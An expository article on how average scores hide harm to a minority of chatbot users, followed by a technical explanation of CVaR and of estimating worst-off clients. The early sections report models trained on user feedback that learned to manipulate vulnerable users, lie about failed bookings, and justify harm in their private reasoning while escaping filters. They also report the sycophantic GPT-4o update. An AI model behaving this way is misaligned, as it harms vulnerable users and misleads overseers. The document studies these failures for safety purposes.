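One sycophancy test asks quiz questions and adds a remark such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. The toxicity test asks a model to complete unfinished sentences. Neither includes a gullible person with a gambling problem, so neither triggers the behaviour. A random sample of the therapy users would have been more relevant, but only about eight in a sample of 400 would have been gameable. A model that encouraged all eight and behaved perfectly with everyone else would still score 98%.

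Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the harm during training by mixing in examples from two public collections of safety data, which together made up as much as 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the scores on the public tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, screen the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried a simple instruction, a longer list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. In another version, they used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy setting, it removed most of the overtly harmful conversations, but the trained model still learned to produce harmful replies from the remaining borderline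 cases.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter missed much of this, even though its instructions specifically mentioned that users couldn't see the errors. Travellers who have been talked out of a trip may never find out why, so this harm is harder for them to notice than a false confirmation, which they discover at the airport.

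Reading the model's reasoning was also an unreliable check. A model trained with 10% gameable users and given a private space to think before replying nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Another model could still recognise the open encouragement in therapy conversations as harmful. But someone has to check conversations with the affected users, and usually only the developer has access to those.

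It is unclear how far these results apply to commercial chatbots. The same harmful behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, so it was not limited to one small model. But the users were simulated, the conversations in the main experiments lasted only one or two exchanges, and parts of the set-up were deliberately unrealistic, including a booking tool that always failed. Williams and colleagues reply that their results need only a small minority of real users to resemble the gameable ones. That seems right about the incentive, but its strength in practice also depends on how much weight a developer gives to user feedback against other rewards. In these experiments, user feedback was the main reward or the only one.

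### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

Within months, OpenAI gave user feedback more weight in a real product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

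The update had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially judged that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that in some cases ChatGPT's memory of a user made the effects worse, though it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy in general.

Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared aggregate measures, such as ratings and usage. These results were good, as were those of most automated tests. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the model because users seemed to like it. It later called this the wrong decision.

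The case supports part of the argument from the simulations. Real users rewarded agreeable replies, and a favourable average hid a problem that a few attentive testers had partly noticed. But OpenAI gave no breakdown by user, so the episode isn't evidence that the model had learned to single out vulnerable people. It may have become more flattering to everyone. Even then, most of the harm could fall on a minority, because flattery about a poem is mostly harmless but the same tone can be dangerous for someone in a manic episode.

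OpenAI noted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and that no single default could suit them all. Letting the system adapt to each person is one answer, but personalisation has its own risks.

### Heart reactions as a reward at Meta

Meta has published a more controlled test of training a chatbot with user reactions as a reward. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can put a heart on a reply, which they do for about one message in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart. They added its prediction to the rewards for helpfulness and safety when training versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, then tested those versions on real users.

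With a small weight on hearts, the rate of heart reactions rose by 9.7%. With three times that weight, it rose by 28%, a large relative gain but about 280 extra hearts per million prompts. The helpfulness score fell by 4% with the smaller weight and 16% with the larger one, and the safety score also fell in both cases. Han and colleagues nevertheless summarise the result as higher positive feedback "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is generous, especially for the larger weight.

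People often leave a heart as a conversation ends, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The models learned this pattern, and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the version with the larger weight, which sometimes said goodbye repeatedly for no reason.

That failure is silly and easy to spot, but two other findings bear more directly on vulnerable users. The predictor sometimes gave appropriate refusals low scores, because users seldom reward a refusal even when it is right, and removing unsafe examples from its training data barely helped. Heart reactions also rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people are probably more vulnerable than when they ask for a recipe.

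Han and colleagues kept separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and they recommend using the heart predictor only alongside other checks. Their results are averages over prompts, so they can't show whether any group of users was treated worse. Reactions are also rare, so it would help to know who gives them. If a small group of enthusiastic users leaves most of the hearts, a reward built on hearts mainly reflects that group's taste.

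### Conversations that users rate highly and may regret

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined whether real people approve of replies that harm them. The researchers used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025, without reading individual ones. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

The researchers looked for conversations with *disempowerment potential*, meaning those that could lead a person to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. In severe cases, Claude confirmed a user's belief that others were conspiring against them, or users sent messages to a partner exactly as Claude had written them. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what happened afterwards.

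According to Anthropic's summary, about one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. The figure was one in 2,100 for moral judgements and one in 6,000 for actions. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance in an acute crisis.

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% in software development. Software made up about 40% of all conversations, which pulled the overall rate down. Somebody who uses Claude only to talk about a failing marriage therefore faces a rate closer to 8% than to the average.

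Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than the rest. The share fell well below the usual level when users had apparently acted on Claude's advice or moral judgement against their own values, partly because such conversations often included expressions of regret. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably.

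That last group most resembles the gameable users in the simulations, because they are worse off and their ratings don't show it. When users notice the harm, their ratings can correct a model, at least if they return to the conversation to complain. But training on ratings from users who have come to believe in a conspiracy would teach the model to confirm other conspiracies.

Anthropic's training signal seems less prone than raw ratings to favour disempowering replies. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such replies, drew 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a preference model to choose among them. Preference models predict which reply people would favour, and developers use them as a reward in training. This one had been trained to value helpful, honest and harmless replies. Choosing from more replies, which gives the model's preferences more influence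 over the result, did not much change how often the chosen reply was disempowering.

So the preference model pushed Claude neither towards the harm, as training on raw thumbs-up ratings might, nor away from it. The prompts were artificial and the automated grader was inconsistent. The test also didn't measure whether the preference model favours different replies for different kinds of user, which is the behaviour the simulations produced.

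The prevalence figures also call for caution. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the conversations on a four-level scale, and over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which still leaves room for a lot of disagreement. The study also looked at each conversation in isolation, so it can't distinguish users who are harmed repeatedly from those who had one bad conversation. If people have ten conversations a week and one in 1,300 is severe at random, about 0.8% of users have a severe conversation each week. If the severe cases instead come from the same few people, in every conversation they have, less than 0.08% of users are affected, but those people are much worse off.

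Among the rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why. The models may have changed, users may have become more willing to discuss personal matters, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

### How many users show signs of crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Around 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and a partly overlapping 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

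The Decoder converted these shares into numbers of people, based on the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time. OpenAI has since reported 1.2 billion, in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* of September 2026, and 0.1% of that is 1.2 million people. The last column below assumes the shares haven't changed since October 2025, which may well be wrong.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1.2 billion users |
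|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The groups overlap, so the rows can't be added. Together they cover between 0.15% and 0.37% of users, or about 1.8 to 4.4 million people at the larger user count. The figures are for a single week. If different people are in crisis each week, many more fall into these groups over a year.

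Such rare signs are hard to count. Suppose 700 people in a million really show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector finds all of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would report about 1,700 people, most of them by mistake. OpenAI makes a similar point and warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

Counting messages instead of users makes the same problem look smaller. Signs of psychosis or mania appear in about 0.01% of messages, one-seventh of the share of users who show them, because people in crisis also send many ordinary messages. If the chatbot handled every one of these messages badly, a quality score averaged over all messages would hardly change.

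These figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Many of those users would be in crisis even if they didn't use it, and some probably get useful help from it. Some people claim in court that it harmed them or their relatives, and OpenAI reports that a California court has brought a number of mental-health cases about ChatGPT into one proceeding. These lawsuits don't show how common such harm is, because most people who are harmed never sue and a claim doesn't prove harm.

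A developer can more directly measure how well the system responds to people in these groups. OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians on an update to GPT-5 in 2025, and estimated that replies falling short of its standards became 65% to 80% less frequent in real use. On a set of deliberately difficult mental-health conversations, its automated grading rated the new model 92% compliant and the previous one 27%. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on hard cases found that it gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies. They agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so the exact percentages aren't very reliable, but the improvement looks real. However, the estimates for real use are relative, so without the original failure rate we can't tell how many people still get a bad reply.

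In May 2026 OpenAI described a further measure, "safety summaries", which are meant to help ChatGPT recognise risks of self-harm or violence that only become clear over time. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries. This suggests that the summaries did not make replies worse for most users, but a general preference test could hardly have detected the benefit to the few they were meant to help. If 0.15% of users always preferred the new replies because the summaries helped them, and everyone else chose at random, the new replies would win 50.075% of comparisons. It would take nearly two million comparisons to distinguish that from a tie.

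## Scoring the worst-off share: worst case, quantile and conditional value at risk

An average over all clients hardly moves when a few of them do badly, so measuring how those few fare takes a score based only on them. The common scores all use a ranking of clients by client value, from lowest to highest. The *minimum* is the lowest value. The *α-quantile* is the value reached after counting up through a share α of the clients. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the mean value among that lowest share α.

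CVaR comes from finance. Rockafellar and Uryasev used it in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* to choose investment portfolios with smaller losses in bad scenarios. According to *Quantile Risk Control* (2022), Williamson and Menon proposed it in 2019 as a measure of fairness, with groups of people in place of scenarios.

Ranking clients requires values on a common scale that reflect how well each client fares, so raw energy use is unsuitable for plants and users' own ratings are unsuitable for chatbots.

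### The ten clients again

In the earlier example, policy A gives nine clients 10 and the tenth −20, policy B gives everyone 6, and policy C spreads A's bad runs at random so that everyone averages 7.

| Measure of client values | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Minimum | −20 | 6 | 7 |
| 10% quantile | −20 | 6 | 7 |
| 20% quantile | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| CVaR at α = 0.1 | −20 | 6 | 7 |
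| CVaR at α = 0.2 | −5 | 6 | 7 |
| CVaR at α = 0.5 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| CVaR at α = 0.75 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

The worst-off 10% of ten clients is one client, so CVaR at α = 0.1 is the same as the minimum. At larger α, some of policy A's well-served clients enter the tail and raise its mean. The tenth client makes up a fraction 0.1/α of the tail and gets 30 less than the others, so for any α from 0.1 upwards

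$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(A) = 10 - 30 \times \frac{0.1}{\alpha} = 10 - \frac{3}{\alpha}$$

This equals policy B's 6 at α = 0.75. A developer who looks at a smaller share will prefer B, and one who looks at a larger share will prefer A. At α = 1 the tail includes everybody, so CVaR is the ordinary mean.

Three quarters of ten clients is seven and a half, and CVaR counts the half client. Under policy A, one client at −20, six at 10 and half of another at 10 sum to 45, so CVaR is 45/7.5 = 6. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, point out that people often take CVaR to be the plain average of everything beyond the quantile, which is wrong when the cut falls in the middle of a case. Counting the fraction lets CVaR change smoothly with α.

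The crossover would occur at a much smaller α if the badly served clients were rarer. With one client in a hundred at −20 and the rest at 10, policy A has a CVaR of 10 − 0.3/α, which equals 6 at α = 0.075. A developer who looked at the worst-off 10% would get a CVaR of 7 for A and choose it. CVaR can hide harm to a minority that is much smaller than α, just as the mean does.

The meaning of α varies between papers. Here, as in Greenberg and colleagues, it is the size of the tail. Much of the finance literature instead works with losses and uses α for the share of cases outside the tail, so an α of 0.95 there corresponds to 0.05 here. Some machine learning papers also follow the finance convention, including *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026).

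### What each measure ignores

A quantile doesn't measure how bad the outcomes below it are. Policy A has the best 20% quantile of the three, and would still have it if the tenth client got −2,000 instead of −20. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, criticizes requirements of the form "meet the limit 99% of the time" because they don't distinguish an inconvenience from a disaster in the other 1%. A quantile can also jump with a tiny change in α. Policy A's quantile is −20 at exactly 10% and 10 at any higher level, which reverses the choice between A and B.

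This insensitivity is sometimes useful. Sarykalin and colleagues note that quantiles are less affected by outliers and that their estimates are more stable, which matters if some extreme values are recording errors. If one plant's meter is broken and reports −2,000, the 20% quantile describes that fleet better.

The minimum has the opposite problem, because it depends on a single client. Suppose the tenth plant has a failing chiller and gets −20 whatever the controller does. The minimum is then −20 under every policy, so it can't distinguish a controller that gets 10 at the other nine plants from one that gets 6. Greenberg and colleagues raise the same difficulty for medicine, where some patients will die under any treatment. CVaR at α = 0.2 still separates the two controllers, at −5 and −7, because it averages the two worst plants and the controller affects one of them. At α = 0.1 it would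 include only the tenth plant and so equal the minimum.

CVaR also misses some differences between policies. It doesn't measure outcomes above the tail, so at α = 0.1 a policy that gave one client 6 and nine clients 10 would score no better than policy B, although nine clients would be better off and none worse off. Within the tail, it measures only the mean. Policy A's CVaR of −5 at α = 0.2 comes from one client at −20 and one at 10, but two clients at −5 each would give the same score. Rockafellar shows that a weighted average of CVaRs at several levels keeps the good mathematical properties of a single CVaR. A developer could therefore combine, for example, the CVaRs for the worst 5% and the worst 20% with the overall mean, if the choice of weights seems easier to defend than the choice of one α.

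Another option is to set a minimum acceptable mean and find how small a group can be before its mean might fall below it. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) proposes reporting this group's share of the population as a certificate of robustness. With a minimum of zero, policy A's certificate is 30%, since 10 − 3/α is zero at α = 0.3. Policy B meets the minimum at every share. A buyer may find "any 30% of our clients break even on average" easier to interpret than a CVaR of −5.

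### The formula

CVaR has a second definition that doesn't involve ranking anybody:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(V) = \max_{c}\left\{ c - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\max(c - V,\, 0)\right]}{\alpha} \right\}$$

Here $c$ is a trial cut-off, and $\max(c - V, 0)$ is a client's shortfall, which is how far its value $V$ lies below $c$, or zero if it lies above. The expectation averages the shortfall over all clients. If exactly a share α of clients lie below $c$, dividing by α gives the average shortfall in that tail, and subtracting the result from $c$ gives the tail's mean value.

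The maximum is reached when $c$ is the α-quantile. Raising $c$ by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and to the shortfall of every client below $c$. The second term, which is subtracted, therefore grows by that amount times the share of clients below $c$, divided by α. Raising $c$ increases the total as long as that share is less than α and decreases it once the share is more than α.

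For policy A at α = 0.75, a cut-off of 0 gives 0 − 2/0.75, or about −2.7. A cut-off of 10 gives 10 − 3/0.75 = 6, which is the CVaR. A cut-off of 13 gives 13 − 6/0.75 = 5, and is too high because every client then has a shortfall.

This form lets a developer who wants to improve the tail adjust the system and the number $c$ together, without knowing in advance which clients will end up in the tail. For losses, where higher is worse, CVaR is the mean of the highest share α, and the developer minimises $c + \mathbb{E}[\max(L - c, 0)]/\alpha$, where $L$ is the loss.

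### CVaR as the worst permitted reweighting

The same number is also the lowest weighted mean that could result if the mix of clients changed, or if an adversary chose it, within certain limits. Each client has a weight $w$ that multiplies its normal importance, so a weight of 1 for everyone gives the ordinary mean. Weights can't be negative, they must average 1, and none may exceed 1/α.

The adversary's best plan is to give the worst-off client the maximum weight, then the next worst, and so on until the weight runs out. *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (2023) describes the same calculation for a list of losses. With ten clients and α = 0.2, the cap is 5 and the weights must add up to 10, so the two worst-off clients get 5 each and the others get nothing. In general, the worst-off share α of clients get equal weight and the rest get none, so the weighted mean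 is CVaR.

A short argument confirms that no other weighting does worse and that the result matches the formula. For any permitted weights and any cut-off $c$,

$$\mathbb{E}[wV] = c - \mathbb{E}[w(c - V)] \;\ge\; c - \mathbb{E}[w \max(c - V, 0)] \;\ge\; c - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(c - V, 0)]}{\alpha}$$

The equality holds because the weights average 1. The next step replaces $c - V$ with something at least as large, and the last one replaces $w$ with its cap. So every permitted weighted mean is at least as high as the formula's bracket for every $c$, including the best one. The adversary's plan, with $c$ at the α-quantile, turns both inequalities into equalities, because it gives full weight to everyone below the cut-off and none to anyone above. Hence

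$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(V) = \min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}[wV], \qquad 0 \le w \le \frac{1}{\alpha}, \quad \mathbb{E}[w] = 1$$

Maximising CVaR is therefore a form of *distributionally robust optimisation*, which means training for the least favourable reweighting of the data within some limit. At α = 1 the cap is 1, so the adversary can't change the weights and the result is the mean. As α approaches zero, the cap disappears and the adversary can put all the weight on the worst client. Rockafellar gives a general theorem that every measure of risk satisfying a short list of consistency rules is the worst case over some set of reweightings. A quantile breaks one of these rules, so no set of reweightings produces it.

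*Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) studies adversaries limited by the total distance between the old and new weights, instead of by a cap on each weight as in CVaR. Duchi and Namkoong acknowledge that it is hard to say precisely what size of group such a limit protects, whereas with CVaR the size is simple to state.

### Which groups the guarantee covers

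If a group makes up a share $g$ of the clients, and $g$ is at least α, the group's mean can't be lower than CVaR. This is because averaging over the group gives each member a weight of $1/g$ and everyone else zero, which is within the cap, so the adversary could have chosen these weights. For example, if the worst-off fifth of a chatbot's users average 4, then left-handed users, users who write in Spanish and users over 60 must each average at least 4, provided each group makes up at least a fifth of all users.

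CVaR doesn't require anyone to name the groups or record who belongs to them. *DORO* (2021) uses it to protect groups that aren't labelled in the training data. With α set to the smallest group's share, CVaR of the loss is an upper bound on the worst group's loss. CVaR helps most with combinations of traits that a developer wouldn't think to check. Li and colleagues found that the error of a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin varied significantly between groups defined by age and race together. Checking each age band and each race separately could miss such a group.

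Groups smaller than α have no such guarantee. Suppose one client in a hundred gets −80 and all the others get 10. CVaR at α = 0.2 is 10 − 0.9/0.2 = 5.5, which looks fine. Clients who aren't in the data have no guarantee at any α, because reweighting only changes the weights of clients who are. For example, a CVaR calculated over plants in mild climates doesn't measure how the system performs at a plant in the desert.

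The guarantee can also be pessimistic. The worst-off 20% may have nothing in common, and then every recognisable group of that size does much better than the CVaR. This is a reason to measure known groups directly when auditing for discrimination between them. The pessimism matters less when the concern is the individual client, because the tenth plant is just as badly off if no other plant shares its problems.

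### Averaging within each client first

All of this applies to client values, each of which is an average over one client's runs. If a developer instead took CVaR over the pooled runs, policies A and C would score the same at every α, because their pooled runs have the same distribution. Policy B would also score above C whenever α is below 0.75, although every client does better under C than under B.

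Pooling runs across clients can pick out the wrong client. Say one client's runs score either 30 or −10 with equal probability, and another client's runs always score 0. If both have the same number of runs, the worst quarter of all runs comes entirely from the first client, which averages 10. The second client is served worse on average, but none of its runs appear in the tail.

Greenberg and colleagues average over a client's runs, while Li and colleagues, who study predictors, average the loss over cases with the same value of a chosen attribute, such as age or prompt length, and then take the worst share. If the attribute is detailed enough to single out every case, the averaging has no effect, and they describe this as the most conservative version.

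If clients have equally many runs, the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of the pooled runs is never higher than the CVaR of client values. The pooled figure averages the worst share of runs, whichever clients they came from, while the client figure includes all the runs of each client it counts. An operator that never recorded which client each run came from can therefore use the pooled figure as a cautious lower bound, though not to compare policies. If records identify clients but each has only a few runs, chance still distorts the ranking of clients, and the operator has to correct for that when estimating the tail.

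For harms such as fatal crashes, a developer would want the tail of drives as well as the tail of drivers.

### One number for everyone

The choice of α affects what a system learns as well as how a developer scores finished policies. Suppose the system is a single number θ, such as an adjustment to a temperature setting, and θ is the same for every client. The right value is 0 for 90% of clients and 1 for the other 10%. With squared error, the loss is $\theta^2$ for a majority client and $(1 - \theta)^2$ for a minority client.

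The average loss is

$$0.9\,\theta^2 + 0.1\,(1 - \theta)^2 = 0.09 + (\theta - 0.1)^2$$

which is lowest at θ = 0.1. The majority then loses 0.01 and the minority 0.81.

Now minimise CVaR instead, the mean loss of the worst-off share α. While θ is below 0.5 the minority is worse off, so the tail contains all of the minority and, if α is above 0.1, enough of the majority to fill it:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{0.1\,(1 - \theta)^2 + (\alpha - 0.1)\,\theta^2}{\alpha}$$

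Setting the derivative to zero gives θ = 0.1/α. This formula holds down to α = 0.2, where θ reaches 0.5 and the two kinds of client have equal loss. For smaller α, θ stays at 0.5 because any higher value would make the majority the worse-off group.

| Robustness level α | θ | Minority loss | Majority loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
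| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Lowering α from 1 to 0.5 cuts the minority's loss by 0.17 and raises the average loss by only 0.01, because the average changes very little near its lowest point. Lowering α further to 0.2 cuts the minority's loss by another 0.39 but raises the average by 0.15. The other 90% then have a loss of 0.25, which is 25 times their loss under the average objective. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a loss of that size means to them.

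### Why average training favours the majority

The average objective weights every client equally, and the minority fares worse because it is smaller. Each client pulls θ towards its preferred number with a force proportional to θ's distance from that number, and training settles where the forces balance. When θ = 0.1, it is 0.9 from a minority client's number and 0.1 from a majority client's, so each minority client pulls nine times as hard, but there are nine times as many majority clients. Each group's total pull, its share of clients times its distance, is therefore 0.09.

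With squared error, the balance point θ equals the minority's share of the total weight, which CVaR changes. At α = 0.5, each minority client has the maximum weight of 2, so the minority has 20% of the weight and θ is 0.2. At α = 0.2, the maximum is 5, so the minority has half the weight and θ is 0.5. A minority of 1% would need α = 0.02 to reach θ = 0.5.

Average training weights each group by its share of the training data, which may differ from its share of clients. If the minority makes up 10% of clients but supplies only 2% of the data, average training gives θ = 0.02 and the minority's loss rises to 0.96. Conditions that are rare in the training data are at this disadvantage even if they are no harder to learn than common ones.

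Duchi and Namkoong prove a more general version, with any number of groups, preferred points in many dimensions and random noise around each point. At α = 1 the solution is again the average of the groups' preferred points, weighted by share. As α falls towards zero, the solution approaches the point that minimises the greatest distance to any group's preferred point, which is 0.5 in the example above. They take CVaR over individual noisy observations, so some of the largest losses come from noise in groups that are otherwise well served, and the solution reaches that point only in the limit.

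They also ran a simulation in which one input had an extra effect on the outcome in about 5% of cases. They trained on 2,000 examples and limited how far the examples' weights could move in total from the original weighting. As they allowed more reweighting, the loss at the 90th percentile fell and the average loss rose slightly. The fully robust answer gave the input half of its extra effect in every case, which made it wrong by the same amount for everybody.

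The worst-case objective can only reduce every client's loss to 0.25 here because a single θ has to serve them all. If the system could tell the two kinds of client apart, it could use θ = 0 for one and θ = 1 for the other, and every client would have zero loss.

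## Estimating from real records how the worst-served clients fare

The minimum, the quantile and CVaR are all calculated from each client's true average, but an operator has to estimate those averages from however many runs each client has. The estimation errors don't cancel out among the lowest-scoring clients, because ranking by estimated score pushes clients whose runs happened to go badly toward the bottom.

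Suppose every client has a true success rate of 90%, and the operator observes 20 runs of each. A typical client succeeds about 18 times. Some succeed only 15 or 16 times by chance, and the lowest-scoring tenth average 15.4 successes, or 77%. An operator who took that figure at face value would conclude that a minority is badly served, when all clients are served equally well.

### Splitting, shrinking and waiting

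One correction is to pick the worst-served clients using some runs and score them on others. The operator ranks clients by their odd-numbered runs, takes the lowest tenth, and averages that group's even-numbered runs. If every client's true rate is 90%, bad luck in the odd-numbered runs doesn't affect the even-numbered ones, so the group scores about 90%.

Splitting can overstate how well the worst-served clients fare, though. Suppose one client in ten has a true success rate of 70% and the rest have 95%. If the lowest-scoring tenth is picked using only ten runs per client, about three in ten of those picked are well-served clients that did badly by chance, and they raise the group's score.

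| True success rates | True mean of the worst-off tenth | Lowest tenth on all 20 runs | Chosen on ten runs, scored on the other ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clients at 90% | 90% | 77% | 90% |
| One in ten at 70%, the rest at 95% | 70% | 69% | 78% |

The unsplit score is too low on average, because it comes from the group with the lowest observed results, which are partly due to bad luck. Splitting makes the score too high on average, because the group it picks may not be the true worst-off tenth, and no other tenth can have a lower true mean. Apart from chance error in both scores, the worst-off tenth's true mean lies between them. If the scores are far apart, as in both rows here, the operator needs more runs.

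Another correction shrinks each client's observed average $\bar{R}_i$ towards the overall mean $\bar{R}$:

$$\hat{V}_i = \bar{R} + B\,(\bar{R}_i - \bar{R}), \qquad B = \frac{\text{variance between clients}}{\text{variance between clients} + \text{noise variance}}$$

For a success rate $p$ measured over $n$ runs, the noise variance is $p(1-p)/n$, which is 0.0045 at 90% and 20 runs. The variance between clients is the observed variance minus the noise variance. If all clients are equal, this difference is zero, so $B$ is zero and every client gets an estimate of 90%. In the second row of the table, $B$ is about 0.64, so a client observed at 70% gets an estimate of 78%.

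The shrunken estimate is too generous to a client who really is at 70%. Shrinkage works best when clients are spread evenly around one mean, and it pulls a distinct minority too far towards the majority. Shrunken averages also vary less than the true values, so they make the worst-served clients as a group look better off than they are. Shrunken averages are more useful for deciding which client to look at first, especially when some clients have five runs and others have 500. A raw ranking would put many of the clients with five runs at the top or bottom.

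Only more runs per client reduce the noise itself, and halving it takes about four times as many runs. If every client's true success rate is 90%, the lowest tenth appears to be at 84.5% with 100 runs each and 87.6% with 500.

### Amazon reviewers at the 10th percentile

In the best-known public test of this kind, the clients are Amazon product reviewers. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) included it in *WILDS*, a collection of test problems for machine learning. The task is to predict a review's star rating from its text. They scored models on average accuracy and on accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile.

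A model trained in the ordinary way had an average accuracy of 71.9% on reviewers it hadn't seen before, but 53.8% for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. Accuracy for individual reviewers ranged from 12% to 100%. The gap between the average and the 10th percentile was almost as large for reviewers whose other reviews were in the training data (74.7% and 57.3%), so being new to the model explains little of it.

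Koh and colleagues used 75 reviews per person and checked how much accuracy would vary between people by chance alone. If the model's true accuracy were 71.9% for everybody, the 10th percentile would be 65.4%. The observed 10th percentile was 53.8%, so most of the spread is real. Correcting for chance means subtracting variances rather than the gaps themselves, because the variances from chance and from real differences add up. If true accuracies follow a bell curve, this correction raises the 10th percentile only to about 55%.

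The correction matters more when there are fewer observations. For a similar task with Yelp reviews, Koh and colleagues had 25 reviews per person. Average accuracy was 71.5% and the 10th percentile was 56.0%. If the system were equally accurate for everyone, chance alone would put the 10th percentile at 60.1%. The same calculation as before puts the true 10th percentile near 61%. The raw 10th percentiles for the two sites differ by about two points, and the corrected ones differ by about six.

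A model may score low on some reviewers because their reviews reveal little about the stars they gave. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the gap. They couldn't test it by training a model on the lowest-scoring reviewers alone, because each had too few reviews.

For several years, results at the 10th percentile hardly changed. Koh and colleagues trained a model to do better on the worst-off group, which gave 53.3% at the 10th percentile and lowered the average to 70.0%. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) used an earlier version of the data and only matched ordinary training at the 10th percentile, with a lower average.

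A more recent method raised both numbers. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) gave the model the review to be judged along with 20 others by the same person, without their star ratings, on the theory that people's writing style is a clue to how they hand out stars. So at least some of the low scores came from the model lacking information about the reviewer that the operator already had on file.

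### Searching for a group that nobody has named

When each client has only a few runs, an operator can pool clients that resemble each other. Li and colleagues developed a procedure that uses any recorded attributes to search for the worst-served share α of cases:

1. Divide the records into several parts and set one part aside.
2. On the other parts, train a model to predict the loss from the attributes.
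3. In the part set aside, flag the share α of cases with the highest predicted loss.
4. Average the predicted losses of the flagged cases, then correct this by the average difference between their actual and predicted losses.
5. Repeat with each part set aside in turn, and average the results.

If the flagged cases make up exactly a share α, the predictions in step 4 cancel out and leave the average actual loss of the flagged cases. The procedure is therefore close to choosing the tail on one half of the records and scoring it on the other. Like that method, it can make the tail look better than it is, because a poor prediction model flags the wrong cases. Li and colleagues prove that this error becomes negligible as the amount of data grows, provided the prediction model improves fast enough, and they give a formula for confidence intervals.

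They applied it to 4,788 patients on warfarin, whose best dose can differ by a factor of ten. For these data they suggest an α of 5%, which is the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over. The prediction loss for the worst-served 5% was up to six times the average. Plain linear regression did about as well for the worst-served patients as three other methods, so a hospital would gain little protection from the more complicated ones.

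A second test was closer to a buyer's task of predicting from old records how systems will do later. Four models classified land use in satellite images from 2013 or earlier with nearly equal accuracy, 59% to 61%. One had the lowest average loss, but another, based on a model called CLIP, had the lowest estimated loss for the worst-served groups. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP-based model was the most accurate overall, at 56% against 51% to 53%. It also did best in Africa, where all four did worst, at 38% against 31% to 33%. Choosing by the estimated loss of the worst-served groups, rather than by average loss, would therefore have given a buyer the best model. However, this is only one choice among four models, and even the best model's accuracy in Africa was 23 points below its original average.

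The search can only find groups that the recorded attributes describe. If a controller fails at plants with dirty heat exchangers and nobody recorded when the exchangers were last cleaned, the bad cases will be scattered among ordinary ones and the model in step 2 can't separate them.

### When there are too few clients

Noise in client averages makes the worst-served clients seem to fare worse than they do. Sampling only a few clients can have the opposite effect, because the sample may not include any who are badly served. If 1% of all clients are badly served, a random sample of 100 will include none of them 37% of the time.

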